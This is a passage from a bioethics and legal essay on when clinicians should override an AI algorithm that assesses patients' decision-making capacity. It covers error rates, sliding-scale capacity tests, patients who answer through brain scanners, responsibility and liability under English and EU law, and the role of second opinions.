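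This amounts to a policy of finding incapacity whenever the clinician and the algorithm disagree. Suppose that all 100 patients have refused life-sustaining treatment and that 50 of them have capacity. If the hospital always followed the algorithm, it would make 5 false findings of incapacity and 5 false findings of capacity. If it resolved every disagreement as incapacity, it would make 14 false findings of incapacity and 1 of capacity. This would prevent four deaths among patients who lacked capacity, but nine more patients with capacity would lose the right to refuse treatment.

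The 31% is also an average over both directions, and p can differ greatly between them, depending on how common incapacity is among the patients. Fogal and Schwan, in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, cite a meta-analysis in which 20% of patients with mild cognitive impairment lacked capacity, as did 44% of nursing home residents and 68% of people with learning disabilities. The table applies those rates to the earlier example, assuming that the algorithm correctly assesses 90% of both capable and incapable patients, that the clinician correctly assesses 80% of each, and that their errors are unrelated.

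| Share of patients who lack capacity | Chance the clinician is right when she finds capacity and the algorithm doesn't | Chance she is right when she finds incapacity and the algorithm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 10% |
| 44% | 36% | 26% |
| 68% | 17% | 49% |

In the first row, where 80% of patients have capacity, a clinician who disagrees with an output of incapacity is probably right, even though she is less accurate than the algorithm overall. On these assumptions, she is probably right only if more than about 69% of patients have capacity. A clinician who disagrees with an output of capacity is probably wrong in all three rows. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, she should therefore override the algorithm only in the first row, and only to restore a patient's right to decide.

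These figures apply to a clinician who has no specific reason to disagree with the algorithm. If the clinician has just heard the patient explain the operation correctly, or say that the ventilator is pumping poison into her, that should matter far more than how common incapacity is on the ward. Relying on the group's rate when better evidence is available would also come close to judging the patient by her diagnosis.

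### Who may set the costs

The formula does not establish whether an unchosen death is three times as bad as unwanted treatment, ten times as bad, or no worse. Somebody has to decide that, and the clinician at the bedside is a poor choice. Ms B's doctors were too distressed by her request to carry it out, and they would probably have given her death great weight. Another team might have given it less, and her right to refuse would then have depended on who was on duty.

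English law has largely settled the question for the courts. *Risk and Capacity*, by Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, traces how. In 1993 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, assumed that judges would want stronger proof of incapacity when the consequences were graver. But in 2008 the House of Lords rejected any such variation in *Re B*, a child-protection case unrelated to Ms B. Lady Hale held that the standard was the "simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less", however serious the consequences. The Mental Capacity Act uses the same standard, so Shipsides and colleagues conclude that a court cannot ask for more evidence because the stakes are high. In the formula, this means the court has to treat the two errors as equally bad.

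Most findings never reach a court, and the law is more flexible for these. Section 5 of the Act requires only a reasonable belief that the patient lacks capacity. Shipsides and colleagues expect the threshold for such a belief to be low when a doctor has little time and the treatment would save the patient's life. A doctor needs to be more careful before relying on a refusal that could kill the patient. In *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), a man with symptoms of a mental disorder repeatedly refused life-saving treatment, and his doctors accepted his refusals without questioning his capacity. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life.

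Shipsides and colleagues infer that higher risk calls for more time and effort in the assessment. This seems sensible for overrides in general. In version 1, the possibility that Ms B will die is a good reason for the clinician to examine her thoroughly before overriding an output of incapacity, but not a reason to keep insisting that she lacks capacity after that examination has shown that she probably has it.

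American clinicians have more room to consider a decision's risks. According to Fogal and Schwan, the American Psychiatric Association endorses requiring greater ability for riskier decisions in its guidance, as do the American Bar Association and the American Psychological Association in a joint handbook.

Developers may also weight one kind of error more heavily than the other without saying so. An algorithm that returns a category needs a cut-off. If it classifies patients as lacking capacity whenever the probability of incapacity exceeds 25%, the cut-off implies that a false finding of capacity is three times as bad as a false finding of incapacity. A clinician who then applies the same ratio counts that extra weight twice. To avoid this, she needs to know the probability and the cut-off as well as the category.

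### The sliding scale

The formula varies how confident a clinician must be. The best-known proposals for taking risk into account go further and vary how much ability the patient must have. In the 1980s, the ethicist James Drane proposed three levels. As Appel describes them, a patient needs the least ability to make a safe decision that is clearly in her interests. She needs to understand the options and their risks when the diagnosis is doubtful or the treatment is more dangerous or less effective. Drane kept the strictest test for choices that seem very dangerous and contrary to both professional and public reason. Ms B's request would have fallen under this test.

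The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock replaced the three levels with a continuum, in which the required ability rises with the expected harm of the patient's choice. They argued that this best balances the patient's freedom against her welfare. Judges said similar things, including Butler-Sloss, who wrote in 1997, five years before Ms B's case, that graver decisions require greater competence.

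Clinicians seem to follow some version of the scale. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists working with general hospital patients in three jurisdictions, describes a woman with anorexia who had difficulty swallowing. An assessor found she lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found she had capacity. The lower risk seems to have been at least part of the reason for the new finding, though her ability may also have improved in the meantime.

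Ethicists disagree about how risk should affect capacity assessments. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 articles and books that take a position. Twenty-two supported requiring more ability when the risk is higher. Twelve supported requiring only more evidence or confidence, as the formula does, and seven supported neither. None of the critics objected to requiring more confidence, although some writers doubt that the two approaches differ in practice.

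The most common objection is that the sliding scale makes refusing harder than consenting. A patient who needs a safe operation to save her life could have enough ability to accept it but not to refuse it. Critics find this incoherent because a person choosing between two options has to understand both. It also means that a patient keeps the right to decide only as long as she agrees with her doctors.

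Among defenders of the scale, Buchanan and Brock accepted the result, and Brock also argued that consenting and refusing involve different reasoning. Others think that a refusal may give a doctor a reason to assess the patient, but that whatever the doctor finds should apply to consent and refusal alike. This last reply is the most convincing because it explains why doctors look harder at refusals without claiming that a patient's capacity depends on which answer the patient gives.

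The position under the Mental Capacity Act is much the same. Under section 3, the relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, so a patient has to understand the same things whether she says yes or no. Shipsides and colleagues show how risk can still matter indirectly. Two people might have identical brain injuries, but one wants to invest a small part of his savings and the other nearly all of them. The second has to understand how a loss would affect his ability to pay for care, so he might lack capacity when the first does not.

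The objection still partly applies to the formula. A false finding of capacity usually does little harm if the patient has accepted treatment that a surrogate would also accept. If she refuses that treatment, the same false finding may lead to her death. A clinician who was 60% sure of the patient's capacity might therefore act on her consent but not on her refusal. This is a coherent way to decide under uncertainty, but it would be misleading to record that the patient lost capacity between agreeing to treatment and refusing it an hour later.

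### Complexity instead of severity

Mellgard and Gligorov (2022), in *Complexity, Not Severity*, would keep a sliding scale but base it on how hard the decision is for the particular patient. Severity and complexity often diverge. An appendectomy may be easy to understand precisely because the choice is between life and death. Comparing two chemotherapies with similar side effects and limited benefits can be very difficult, even if refusing both would do little harm. Mellgard and Gligorov also object that an assessor cannot judge severity without applying her own view of which harms are serious, and the point of respecting capacity is to let the patient judge that.

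Complexity depends on the patient's impairments as well as the decision. People with early Alzheimer's disease have particular trouble learning new information, so a patient may be unable to make decisions about a newly diagnosed illness but still able to make them about the diabetes she has had for twenty years. She may also be able to choose a surrogate, because that choice relies on relationships and values she already has.

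But the evidence for separating complexity from severity is thin. Mellgard and Gligorov discuss a 2011 study of people with Alzheimer's disease by Scott Kim and colleagues. Of the participants whom assessors found incapable of consenting to a drug trial, 37.7% were still judged capable of appointing someone to decide for them. So were 54.8% of those found incapable of consenting to a trial that included sham surgery. The results fit two explanations. Appointing someone might be an easier decision than joining a trial, or the assessors might have required less ability for it because it seemed less risky.

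Mellgard and Gligorov argue that consenting to a treatment and refusing it can be different decisions. A patient who has always wanted to prolong her life only has to apply that value to accept dialysis, but she has to revise it to refuse. By the same reasoning, a patient who has always put independence ahead of a long life might find refusal easier. This makes their scale fairer than Drane's, because it does not automatically favour whatever the doctor recommends. But it is hard to reconcile with English law, which requires both patients to understand the consequences of accepting and of refusing.

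Judged by complexity alone, Ms B's decision would have required fairly little ability. She had to understand that she would almost certainly never breathe unaided and that she would die without the ventilator. Many people would feel that a doctor should be especially careful before acting on that decision because of the harm a mistake would do, which complexity alone does not account for. A hospital could, without contradiction, use complexity to determine how much ability a patient needs and the stakes to determine how thoroughly clinicians must check that she has it.

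### Is capacity partly a value judgment?

Understanding, appreciation and reasoning come in degrees, but a finding of capacity is either yes or no, so someone has to decide how much of each is enough. Ten of the works that Berens and Kim reviewed argue that this makes every assessment partly a value judgment.

Fogal and Schwan illustrate the point with two imaginary patients. Hansel and Gretel are both 40, both have moderate paranoia and mania, and both refuse to let doctors amputate an infected toe. They doubt that the operation is necessary, partly because of their paranoia. Their abilities are identical and their decisions equally complex. The only difference is that Hansel has other illnesses, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, whereas doctors could treat it in Gretel.

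Fogal and Schwan think that doctors should accept Gretel's refusal but not Hansel's. The sliding scale gets that result by declaring that Gretel has capacity and Hansel lacks it. Yet Hansel's mind is no different from Gretel's. The difference is how much his doctors stand to lose by respecting his wishes. So a finding that Hansel lacks capacity merely restates the conclusion that his doctors should overrule him, without justifying it, and conceals that they are doing so for his own good.

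A single threshold for everyone would avoid this, but then both patients could refuse or neither could. Fogal and Schwan would rather abandon the concept of capacity. Clinicians would measure how autonomous a patient's decision is on a validated scale, and only then openly weigh her autonomy against her welfare to decide whether she should have the final say. Her decision would always stand if its autonomy was above a level that most adults could reach. Fogal and Schwan leave open how the law would accommodate this, and under the present law in England, high stakes alone would not allow a doctor to override a capable patient.

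Appel and Mirza would make the patient's values central to the test of capacity. In Appel's procedure, the clinician first establishes the patient's longstanding values from conversation, relatives, advance directives and records. If her present choice fits them, she has capacity, even if her reasons are illogical. If it doesn't, the clinician looks for a coherent explanation, such as a religious conversion. If there is none, the clinician tries to treat whatever may be impairing her, and finds incapacity only if treatment is unlikely to work. The test would help Christian Scientists, who reject the idea that medicine works and might fail the four abilities test all their lives.

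A choice can fit a patient's values by accident, which weakens this test. A delirious man who has always disliked hospitals may refuse antibiotics without knowing that he is ill. The test would also blur the line between a capacity algorithm and a preference predictor, since software could apply much of it by comparing a patient's choice with her past statements. Her values seem more useful as evidence of how much harm a mistaken finding would do. If a refusal clearly fits them, a false finding of capacity is less likely to lead to a death she would not have wanted.

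### What "more accurate" would then mean

If capacity is partly a value judgment, the claim that an algorithm is more accurate than doctors is less persuasive. Suppose developers train an algorithm to match an expert panel's findings, including its finding that Hansel lacks capacity. The algorithm will learn both how the panel judges patients' abilities and how much risk the panel will let an impaired patient take. A clinician could agree with the panel about what Hansel can understand and still think he should be allowed to refuse. It would be misleading to count her finding as the same kind of error as misreading his answers.

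But much of the claim still holds. It is a matter of fact whether Hansel can explain the operation, believes that his toe is infected, and gives the same answers the next day. An algorithm could judge these things better than doctors do. Once the law or a hospital has decided how much ability a decision requires, whether a patient has that much is also largely a factual question. Similarly, examiners had to choose the pass mark for a driving test, but they can still wrongly fail a candidate who meets it.

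The value judgment also gives clinicians no reason to prefer their own findings. A psychiatrist knows more than most people about delusions, but she has no special authority over how much risk a stranger may take with his own life. If the panel's values are a doubtful basis for taking away Hansel's right to decide, her values are too.

A clinician who disagrees with an algorithm therefore needs to know whether the disagreement is about the patient's abilities or about how much ability is enough. Software that reported on each of the four abilities separately would make this easier to see. Better evidence about what the patient can do is a good reason to override. If the clinician differs only in how much risk she would tolerate, she should apply the legal standard, because otherwise patients with the same abilities would have different rights depending on their doctor.

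### A patient who answers through a scanner

All of this assumes that the clinician can check the algorithm's output by talking to the patient, which is impossible with some patients. Appel describes research by the neuroscientist Adrian Owen on people diagnosed as being in a persistent vegetative state, apparently awake but unaware. Owen used functional MRI, which detects changes in brain activity, and asked one man to imagine playing tennis for yes and walking around his house for no. The man correctly answered questions about his life, such as whether he had brothers and where he had last travelled before his accident five years earlier. The researchers did not know the answers and checked them with his family.

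Suppose such a patient depends on a feeding tube. When asked whether he wants doctors to stop using it, he answers yes. An algorithm that analyses his decoded answers classifies him as having capacity, but the clinician doubts that he does.

She can at least test whether he is communicating. If the decoded answers were random, the chance of getting ten yes-or-no questions right would be 1 in 1,024. Ten correct answers would show that he can hear, remember and follow instructions, but not that he can decide about the tube. She could test his understanding by asking whether he will die without it, then reversing the wording so that the correct answer is no. Asking whether he believes this applies to him would give her some evidence of appreciation.

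Reasoning is much harder to test. Ms B could explain in her own words why she wanted to die, but this man can only accept or reject reasons that somebody else suggests. Appel is unsure how far such limited answers can establish full understanding.

The software may also decode his answers incorrectly. If it reads each answer correctly 90% of the time, it has a 10% chance of misreading his final answer about the tube. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would reduce this to about 3% if the errors were unrelated. But if he has misunderstood the question, he may give the same mistaken answer every time.

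The clinician loses her usual advantage over the algorithm because she has only the same decoded answers. If the algorithm were right about 90% of such patients and she had no evidence of her own, p would be about 10%. Overriding would be justified only if a false finding of capacity were more than nine times as bad as a false finding of incapacity. But it is hard to see how anyone could establish the 90%. A panel of experts would have to judge the patient from the same signals, so its agreement with the algorithm would prove little. Without a credible value for p, the formula cannot justify either following the output or overriding it.

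An output of incapacity would be even less informative if it were based on a lack of decoded answers. Only some of the patients Owen studied showed awareness. A patient who does not respond may be unaware, but he may also be asleep, deaf or unable to imagine playing tennis on request. The 2026 review *Informed Consent in Patients with Aphasia* similarly suggests that adapting communication for people whose brain injuries have damaged their language may make assessors less likely to underestimate their remaining abilities, although the evidence is preliminary. A clinician who suspects that an unresponsive patient is aware has good reason to repeat the test, but does not yet have good reason to find that the patient has capacity.

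The Mental Capacity Act allows a patient to communicate by any means, which presumably includes a scanner. If the clinician still cannot establish that the man has capacity after every practicable attempt to help him, whoever decides for him must consider his present wishes, and a consistent yes to the tube is evidence of them. His answers can then influence the decision without being treated as proof of capacity. But if he does have capacity, someone else will be making a decision that he has already made.

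## Who is responsible for the decision

If a patient dies because of a wrong finding about her capacity, several people and organisations may have contributed. MacIntyre and colleagues point out that someone, usually the treating physician, has traditionally been accountable for such decisions. The physician often takes advice from psychiatrists, senior doctors and an ethics committee. They thought it would be less clear how to improve the system after a bad outcome if an algorithm had made the decision.

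### Four kinds of responsibility

People use the word "responsible" in at least four ways. One is to say that a person caused an outcome, which lawyers usually test by asking whether it would have happened but for what she did. Ms B would have lived longer if a doctor had not switched off her ventilator, so that doctor was a cause of her death in this sense.

A person is to blame if she did something wrong and had no good excuse. The doctor who switched off the ventilator was not to blame, because Ms B was entitled to refuse it. One of Ms B's earlier doctors, who felt she was being asked to kill Ms B, seems to have confused switching off the ventilator with being to blame for the death.

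Some people must answer for an outcome because of their role. They have to explain what happened, put right what they can and try to prevent it from happening again. The head of a ward may have to do this after a mistake she neither made nor could have prevented.

Finally, a person or organisation is liable if a court can order them to compensate someone. Ms B's hospital trust was liable to her for trespass, even though its staff had kept her alive deliberately and not through carelessness.

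### When the clinician follows a wrong output

Suppose a patient on a ventilator asks her doctors to switch it off. She lacks capacity because she cannot retain the fact that she will die without it, but a capacity algorithm classifies her as having capacity. The treating clinician accepts the output after a brief conversation with her, then asks a consulting psychiatrist for a second opinion. The psychiatrist reads the notes and agrees. The patient dies. She had appointed her daughter as her surrogate, but nobody asked the daughter to decide.

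| | Cause of the death? | To blame? | Must answer for | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, if the clinician would otherwise have found incapacity | If it knew, or should have checked, that the algorithm did badly on patients like her | How the algorithm works and why it was wrong | Possibly, depending on the country |
| Hospital | Yes, on the same condition | If it bought the software without testing it, or gave staff no time to examine patients | Choosing and monitoring the algorithm, and the patient's care as a whole | The most likely defendant |
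| Treating clinician | Yes | If a proper conversation would have revealed the problem | The finding | If she was negligent, though her employer would normally pay |
| Consultant | Only if his disagreement would have changed the finding | If he should have examined the patient and did not | His own opinion | If he was negligent |
| Surrogate | No | No | Nothing, because the finding left her no decision to make | No, and she may be the one who sues |

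One party's fault does not reduce another's. A hospital that gave its staff five minutes for each assessment may be badly at fault, but that does not excuse a clinician who spent those five minutes reading the chart instead of talking to the patient. Nobody may be to blame, though somebody would still have to answer to the daughter for the decision. For example, the patient might have explained her situation convincingly that afternoon and forgotten it by the evening, and the developer might have been open about how often its algorithm made mistakes.

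### When the clinician overrides

If the clinician in this example overrides the algorithm and finds that the patient lacks capacity, she has corrected its mistake, and the patient's daughter then decides. The daughter may ask the doctors to stop the ventilator because she is sure her mother would have wanted that, and her mother may die, as she would have without the override. The daughter is responsible for representing her mother's wishes faithfully, but not for the finding of incapacity, which she had no means of checking.

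A clinician can also be wrong to override the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm correctly classifies a patient as lacking capacity, but the clinician finds that the patient has it, and the patient dies. The developer did not contribute to this death, unless its software had produced so many false alarms that staff had learned to ignore it. The hospital is still responsible for how it trained the clinician. The consultant may share the blame if he agreed with the clinician without examining the patient, since the hospital then had his signature but no second assessment. The daughter again had no decision to make.

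The clinician is now the main cause of the patient's death, and the warning she rejected is in the record. She is not necessarily to blame, because a careful assessor with good reasons can still be wrong. But she is more alone in her responsibility than a clinician who followed a wrong output, even if both took the same care.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome although it seems that somebody should be. Applied to a wrong output about capacity, the argument runs as follows:

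1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she could control what led to it and could foresee roughly what might happen.
2. The developer did not write the rule that produced the output. The algorithm derived it from data, so the developer could not foresee what it would return for this patient.
3. The clinician did not control how the algorithm reached its output and could not see what it had relied on.
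4. The algorithm cannot be responsible, because it cannot be at fault or make amends.
5. Nobody else had more control than the developer and the clinician, so nobody is responsible.

It is reasonable to blame people only for what they controlled, but people often have to answer for things they did not control, as a hospital's chief executive does after an outbreak of infection. So even if nobody controlled the algorithm's output, someone may still have to answer for it.

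Developers can also foresee more than the argument implies. They may not know that their algorithm will be wrong about a particular woman, but they can find out that it is wrong about one patient in ten and which patients it does worst on. Drug companies know about side effects in much the same way.

A clinician who may override the algorithm and has time to examine the patient controls the finding about capacity, even though she does not control the algorithm's output. This is a reason to allow overrides even if they do not make findings more accurate. If a hospital forbade them, clinicians would be signing findings they could not change, and the argument that they are not responsible for those findings would be much more convincing.

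Other philosophers reply that there is no gap in responsibility, because people's roles already assign the duty to answer. A doctor who makes a finding answers for it whatever tools she used, just as she would for a diagnosis based on a faulty blood test. This is persuasive about who must explain the death and try to prevent another. It does not show that anybody is to blame, and the daughter may be unsatisfied to learn that everyone acted reasonably. But doctors made blameless mistakes about capacity long before algorithms existed. A more practical weakness is that roles take time to develop. Hospitals know who answers for a blood test, but it is less obvious who answers for software that has become less accurate since the hospital bought it.

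Another proposal is for everyone involved to accept part of the responsibility in advance. For a capacity algorithm, the developer might publish error rates for different groups of patients and investigate reported mistakes. The hospital would test the algorithm on its own patients, the clinician would examine each patient, and the consultant would form an opinion before seeing the output. This makes sense because each can find out things the others cannot, but each may also assume that someone else has checked. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* mentions a study in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lung, yet it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases. Sharing responsibility therefore works only if each task is assigned to a particular person.

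### The clinician as a "liability sink"

Many doctors have the opposite worry, that all the responsibility will fall on them. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws heat away from other parts of a machine. If a company places a clinician at the end of an automated process as a final check, she may become a "liability sink" who bears the liability for developers' and managers' decisions.

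Lawton and colleagues asked NHS doctors to hold mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section. The doctors used six kinds of simulated AI tool, some of which only presented information while others made recommendations. Both the doctors and the actors worried about what would happen if a doctor and a tool disagreed. The researchers report universal agreement that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This is evidence of what people expect, but a court might decide differently.

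Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) says that a doctor may face a negligence claim either for rejecting an output that turns out to have been appropriate or for following a bad one. In one of its two hypothetical examples, a GP follows software that wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the patient has a serious bleed. In the other, a radiologist misses a lung cancer after software has found nothing abnormal on the X-ray.

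In both examples, the doctor taking the blame had some control over what went wrong. The patient on warfarin had recently had diarrhoea and vomiting, which can alter the drug's effect, and the GP could have taken this into account even if the software had only her blood test results. The radiologist looked at the X-ray himself and was falsely reassured. Medical Protection wants the developers to share liability and does not claim that either doctor should escape it. This seems fair, although Medical Protection supports doctors facing claims and so has an obvious interest in the outcome.

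The comparison with a heat sink would be more accurate if a hospital adopted the quick confirmation of clear cases that MacIntyre and colleagues suggested. A clinician who confirmed forty outputs in an afternoon would be signing findings she had no real chance to check. A partial remedy, which Medical Protection attributes to the same white paper, is for AI tools to give clinicians information instead of recommendations. A capacity algorithm could report that a patient gave inconsistent answers about what would happen without the ventilator, and leave the conclusion to the clinician.

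### Negligence in England and Wales

Whether a clinician bears the liability depends partly on the law of negligence. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, advised in September 2026 that the courts' main tests still come from two older cases, *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. Under *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. *Bolitho* requires that opinion to have a logical basis.

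These tests are fairly favourable to a clinician who overrides an algorithm after a proper examination. Experienced psychiatrists often disagree about the same filmed interview, so she could probably find respectable colleagues who would have reached her conclusion. They would be less likely to support a clinician who had never spoken to the patient, whether she had followed the algorithm or overridden it. The dilemma that Medical Protection describes is therefore less serious in law than it may feel on the ward. But it is hard to be confident about this because there is no body of case law on medical AI, as Phillips (2026) notes in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*.

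In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed body that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published the legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement is not binding, although judges have adopted some of the taskforce's earlier statements. Its main conclusion is that existing law can deal with most harm caused by AI.

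The taskforce considers that a professional can be negligent either for using AI badly or for not using it at all. *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (Legal Cheek, 2026) reports the taskforce's example of a radiologist who does not use an accurate and affordable tool for finding tumours. The test is whether a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism would have used the tool. No capacity algorithm is good enough yet for a court to expect doctors to use it. If one became that good, a clinician could still disagree with its output after considering it, but a court would probably want a better explanation from her than it would today.

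Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) warns that a professional who does not understand a tool well enough may be unable to show that she used reasonable care. A clinician who does not know what data the algorithm used would find it hard to justify following or overriding it.

According to Legal Futures, the taskforce thinks a negligence claim for failing to use AI will depend on expert evidence and any guidance from professional bodies. The guidelines on overriding that MacIntyre and colleagues called for could therefore help determine which overrides are negligent. A doctor who had followed respected guidelines would find it much easier to defend a claim.

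The clinician's employer often pays the damages. An employer is normally liable for its staff's negligence, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms* explains that nobody can be liable in this way for an AI system's failures, because the system is not a legal person. This matters less for NHS patients. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that an NHS trust owes its patients a duty it cannot delegate, so it cannot escape liability by blaming a developer for a defect.

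NHS Resolution thinks claims are far more likely against the organisation that treated the patient than against the developer. Its schemes cover negligence by employed staff, even if the staff used AI in a way the hospital had not approved, but they do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. In an NHS hospital, the financial liability therefore falls mainly on the trust. The clinician is more exposed to complaints, disciplinary proceedings and the distress of having made the decision.

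If a false finding of incapacity leads to a claim at all, it is usually for trespass, as in Ms B's case. A negligence claim over a death would probably cost far more than the £100 she received, so a hospital that thought only about money would prefer its clinicians to find incapacity when in doubt.

### Liability for a defective product

Product liability could shift some of the cost to developers, because a claimant has to show that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. In Great Britain, product liability currently applies to AI only if it is part of a physical product, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It would probably cover a capacity algorithm built into a bedside monitor, but not the same algorithm on an ordinary hospital computer.

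The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, including standalone AI. According to Medical Protection's summary, developers can also be liable for unsafe updates and for what a system learns after they sell it, and they cannot limit their liability by contract. If a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove that a complex product was defective or caused the harm, a court may presume the defect or the causal link, provided that it is at least probable.

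The Directive should also apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026, but not in the rest of the United Kingdom, where Medical Protection wants similar legislation. The Law Commission is reviewing product liability, with a consultation due in the second half of 2026.

Even under such a law, a wrong output about capacity would not always lead to compensation. If a developer accurately advertises that its algorithm assesses 90% of patients correctly, a patient in the other 10% will find it hard to argue that the product was defective merely because it was wrong about her. Because there is no gold standard for capacity, she would also struggle to prove that the output was wrong. The type of harm may also be a problem, since product liability traditionally compensates people for death, injury and damaged property. A patient who was kept alive against her will has lost the right to decide,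 which does not fit easily into any of these categories.

The Directive would help clinicians most when they had followed an incorrect output. It would do little for a clinician who overrode a correct one, because the software worked. A reform intended to protect clinicians could therefore make it safer for them to follow an algorithm but no safer to override it.

Some patients would receive nothing under either negligence or product liability law, because nobody was negligent and nothing was defective. In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie proposes that the United States compensate people injured by medical AI from a fund modelled on the one for vaccine injuries. A claimant would not have to prove fault, but someone would still have to decide whether the algorithm had injured her, which could be difficult if she had asked to die.

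### Whom people blame

Clinicians have reason to consider public opinion as well as the law, because public opinion influences who complains and, where juries hear malpractice cases, who wins. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two experiments, published in 2026, that tested how people react to hospitals after a patient is harmed. In the first, the researchers attributed the harm to a human doctor, to AI or to both. Participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved.

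The second experiment compared three ways of working: the AI did the main task with limited oversight, a doctor reviewed the AI's output afterwards, or a doctor combined the AI's contribution with an independent assessment. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less, and were less likely to complain, when the doctor had made an independent assessment.

This gives hospitals a reason to have clinicians examine patients themselves rather than just approve the AI's outputs. It doesn't show how people would judge an override, because the experiments compared ways of working, not doctors who agreed with the AI and doctors who disagreed. The experiments also measured blame for the hospital, which a more closely involved doctor might reduce partly by attracting more blame herself.

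*From Assistance to Autonomy* reports that experiments with mock jurors indicate people do not judge doctors more harshly for following AI advice that agrees with standard care. This is reassuring for a clinician whose finding most of her colleagues would share, but less helpful for one who follows an unusual output or rejects one that her colleagues would have accepted. Ms B's request was rare enough that a jury might have struggled to say what standard care was.

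Surveys suggest that people hold the clinician responsible more often than anyone else, but not always alone. In a Romanian survey, *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, which let respondents choose more than one answer, 77.4% attributed responsibility for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis to the clinician, 49.5% to the developer and 28.3% to the institution. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of the junior doctors thought the clinician alone would be responsible for harm involving AI, and 48% thought the clinician would share responsibility with the hospital, the developer or both. None thought the developer alone would be responsible. Both surveys measured opinions about responsibility in general, so a respondent who chose "the clinician" may have meant any of the four kinds.

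### What a clinician has reason to do

The threshold formula in the previous section counted only harm to the patient, but a clinician will also think about the consequences for herself. Suppose both errors would be equally bad for the patient, so the threshold should be 50%. If the clinician expects a wrong override to cause her three times as much trouble as wrongly following the output, and she considers only her own trouble, her threshold rises to 75%. She will then follow the algorithm even when she is 60% sure it is wrong, and in such cases the patient will get the wrong finding 60% of the time.

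Different ways of assigning responsibility encourage different behaviour.

| How others treat the clinician | What she has reason to do |
|---|---|
| They blame her for any death that follows a finding of capacity | Find incapacity whenever she has doubts, whatever the output |
| They excuse her if she followed the output | Follow it, even if the patient has just given her good evidence against it |
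| They make the developer share the cost of wrong outputs | Follow the output when unsure, since she would bear the blame for a wrong override alone |
| They presume that disagreeing with an accurate algorithm is careless | Override only when her evidence is overwhelming |
| They judge her by how she examined the patient and the reasons she gave | Examine the patient carefully and override if the evidence supports it |

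Only the last of these rewards her for doing what is best for the patient. It is also roughly what *Bolam* and *Bolitho* require, so English law may give clinicians better incentives than they realise. A ban on retaliation like the one in S. 2997 would remove one reason for her to follow an output she disagrees with, but it would not remove her fear of a malpractice claim.

Developers respond to liability too. Chan's economic analysis, *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (2026), points out that they can design both the recommendation and the record on which a later claim will depend. For example, a developer could attach a warning to every output, advising the clinician to reassess the patient before acting on it. After almost any death, the record would then show that the clinician had been warned, although the same warning had appeared for every patient on the ward.

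## What second opinions, ethics committees and courts can settle

A clinician who disagrees with an algorithm's output can ask another psychiatrist to see the patient, take the case to the hospital's ethics committee, or ask the hospital to apply to a court. In some places the patient can challenge the clinician's finding before a tribunal.

| Body | Question it can answer | Does its answer bind? | How fast? | Who can call on it? |
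|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second psychiatrist | Does the patient have the four abilities for this decision, today? | No | Often within days | Usually the treating team, sometimes at the patient's or family's request |
| Ethics committee | Which values are in dispute, and has everyone treated the patient fairly? | Usually not | Depends on the hospital | Depends on the hospital, but often staff, patients and relatives |
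| Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board | Was a finding of incapacity right? | Yes, subject to appeal | Hearing within seven days, decision a day later | The patient |
| Court | Does the patient have capacity, and what treatment is lawful? | Yes, subject to appeal | Often weeks or months | Usually the hospital, the patient or people close to her |

### A second psychiatrist

A second opinion addresses the question the clinician and the algorithm disagree about, and it can come quickly. Ms B's second psychiatrist gave an opinion a day after the first did.

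A second opinion is only advice, because section 5 of England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 depends on what the treating doctor believes. Ontario's *Health Care Consent Act, 1996* similarly makes the treating practitioner's opinion decisive, although one practitioner may determine the patient's capacity on behalf of all the practitioners involved in a plan of treatment. A psychiatrist's report can change the clinician's mind, but she can't use it to justify treatment without consent if she still believes the patient can decide.

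The earlier example of a hundred assessments shows how much a second opinion could help. The clinician and the algorithm disagreed in 26 cases, and the clinician was right in 8 of them. Suppose a psychiatrist examines those 26 patients. She is right 80% of the time, as the clinician is, and her errors are unrelated to the clinician's or the algorithm's. On average, she would support the clinician in 6.4 of the 8 cases where the clinician was right (0.8 × 8) and in 3.6 of the 18 where the clinician was wrong (0.2 × 18).

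When the clinician and the algorithm disagree, the clinician is right 31% of the time. That rises to 64% (6.4 of 10) if the psychiatrist agrees with the clinician and falls to 10% (1.6 of 16) if the psychiatrist agrees with the algorithm. A hospital that followed the majority would make about 93 correct findings out of 100, compared with 90 if it always followed the algorithm.

A second opinion loses this benefit if the psychiatrist reads the clinician's notes and copies their conclusion. The psychiatrist would then confirm all 26 overrides, and the hospital would make only 80 correct findings. In April 2001 Dr L changed his report on Ms B to match Dr E's. He may have had good reasons, but the hospital could no longer be sure that it had two independent opinions. A psychiatrist who sees the algorithm's output first can copy that instead.

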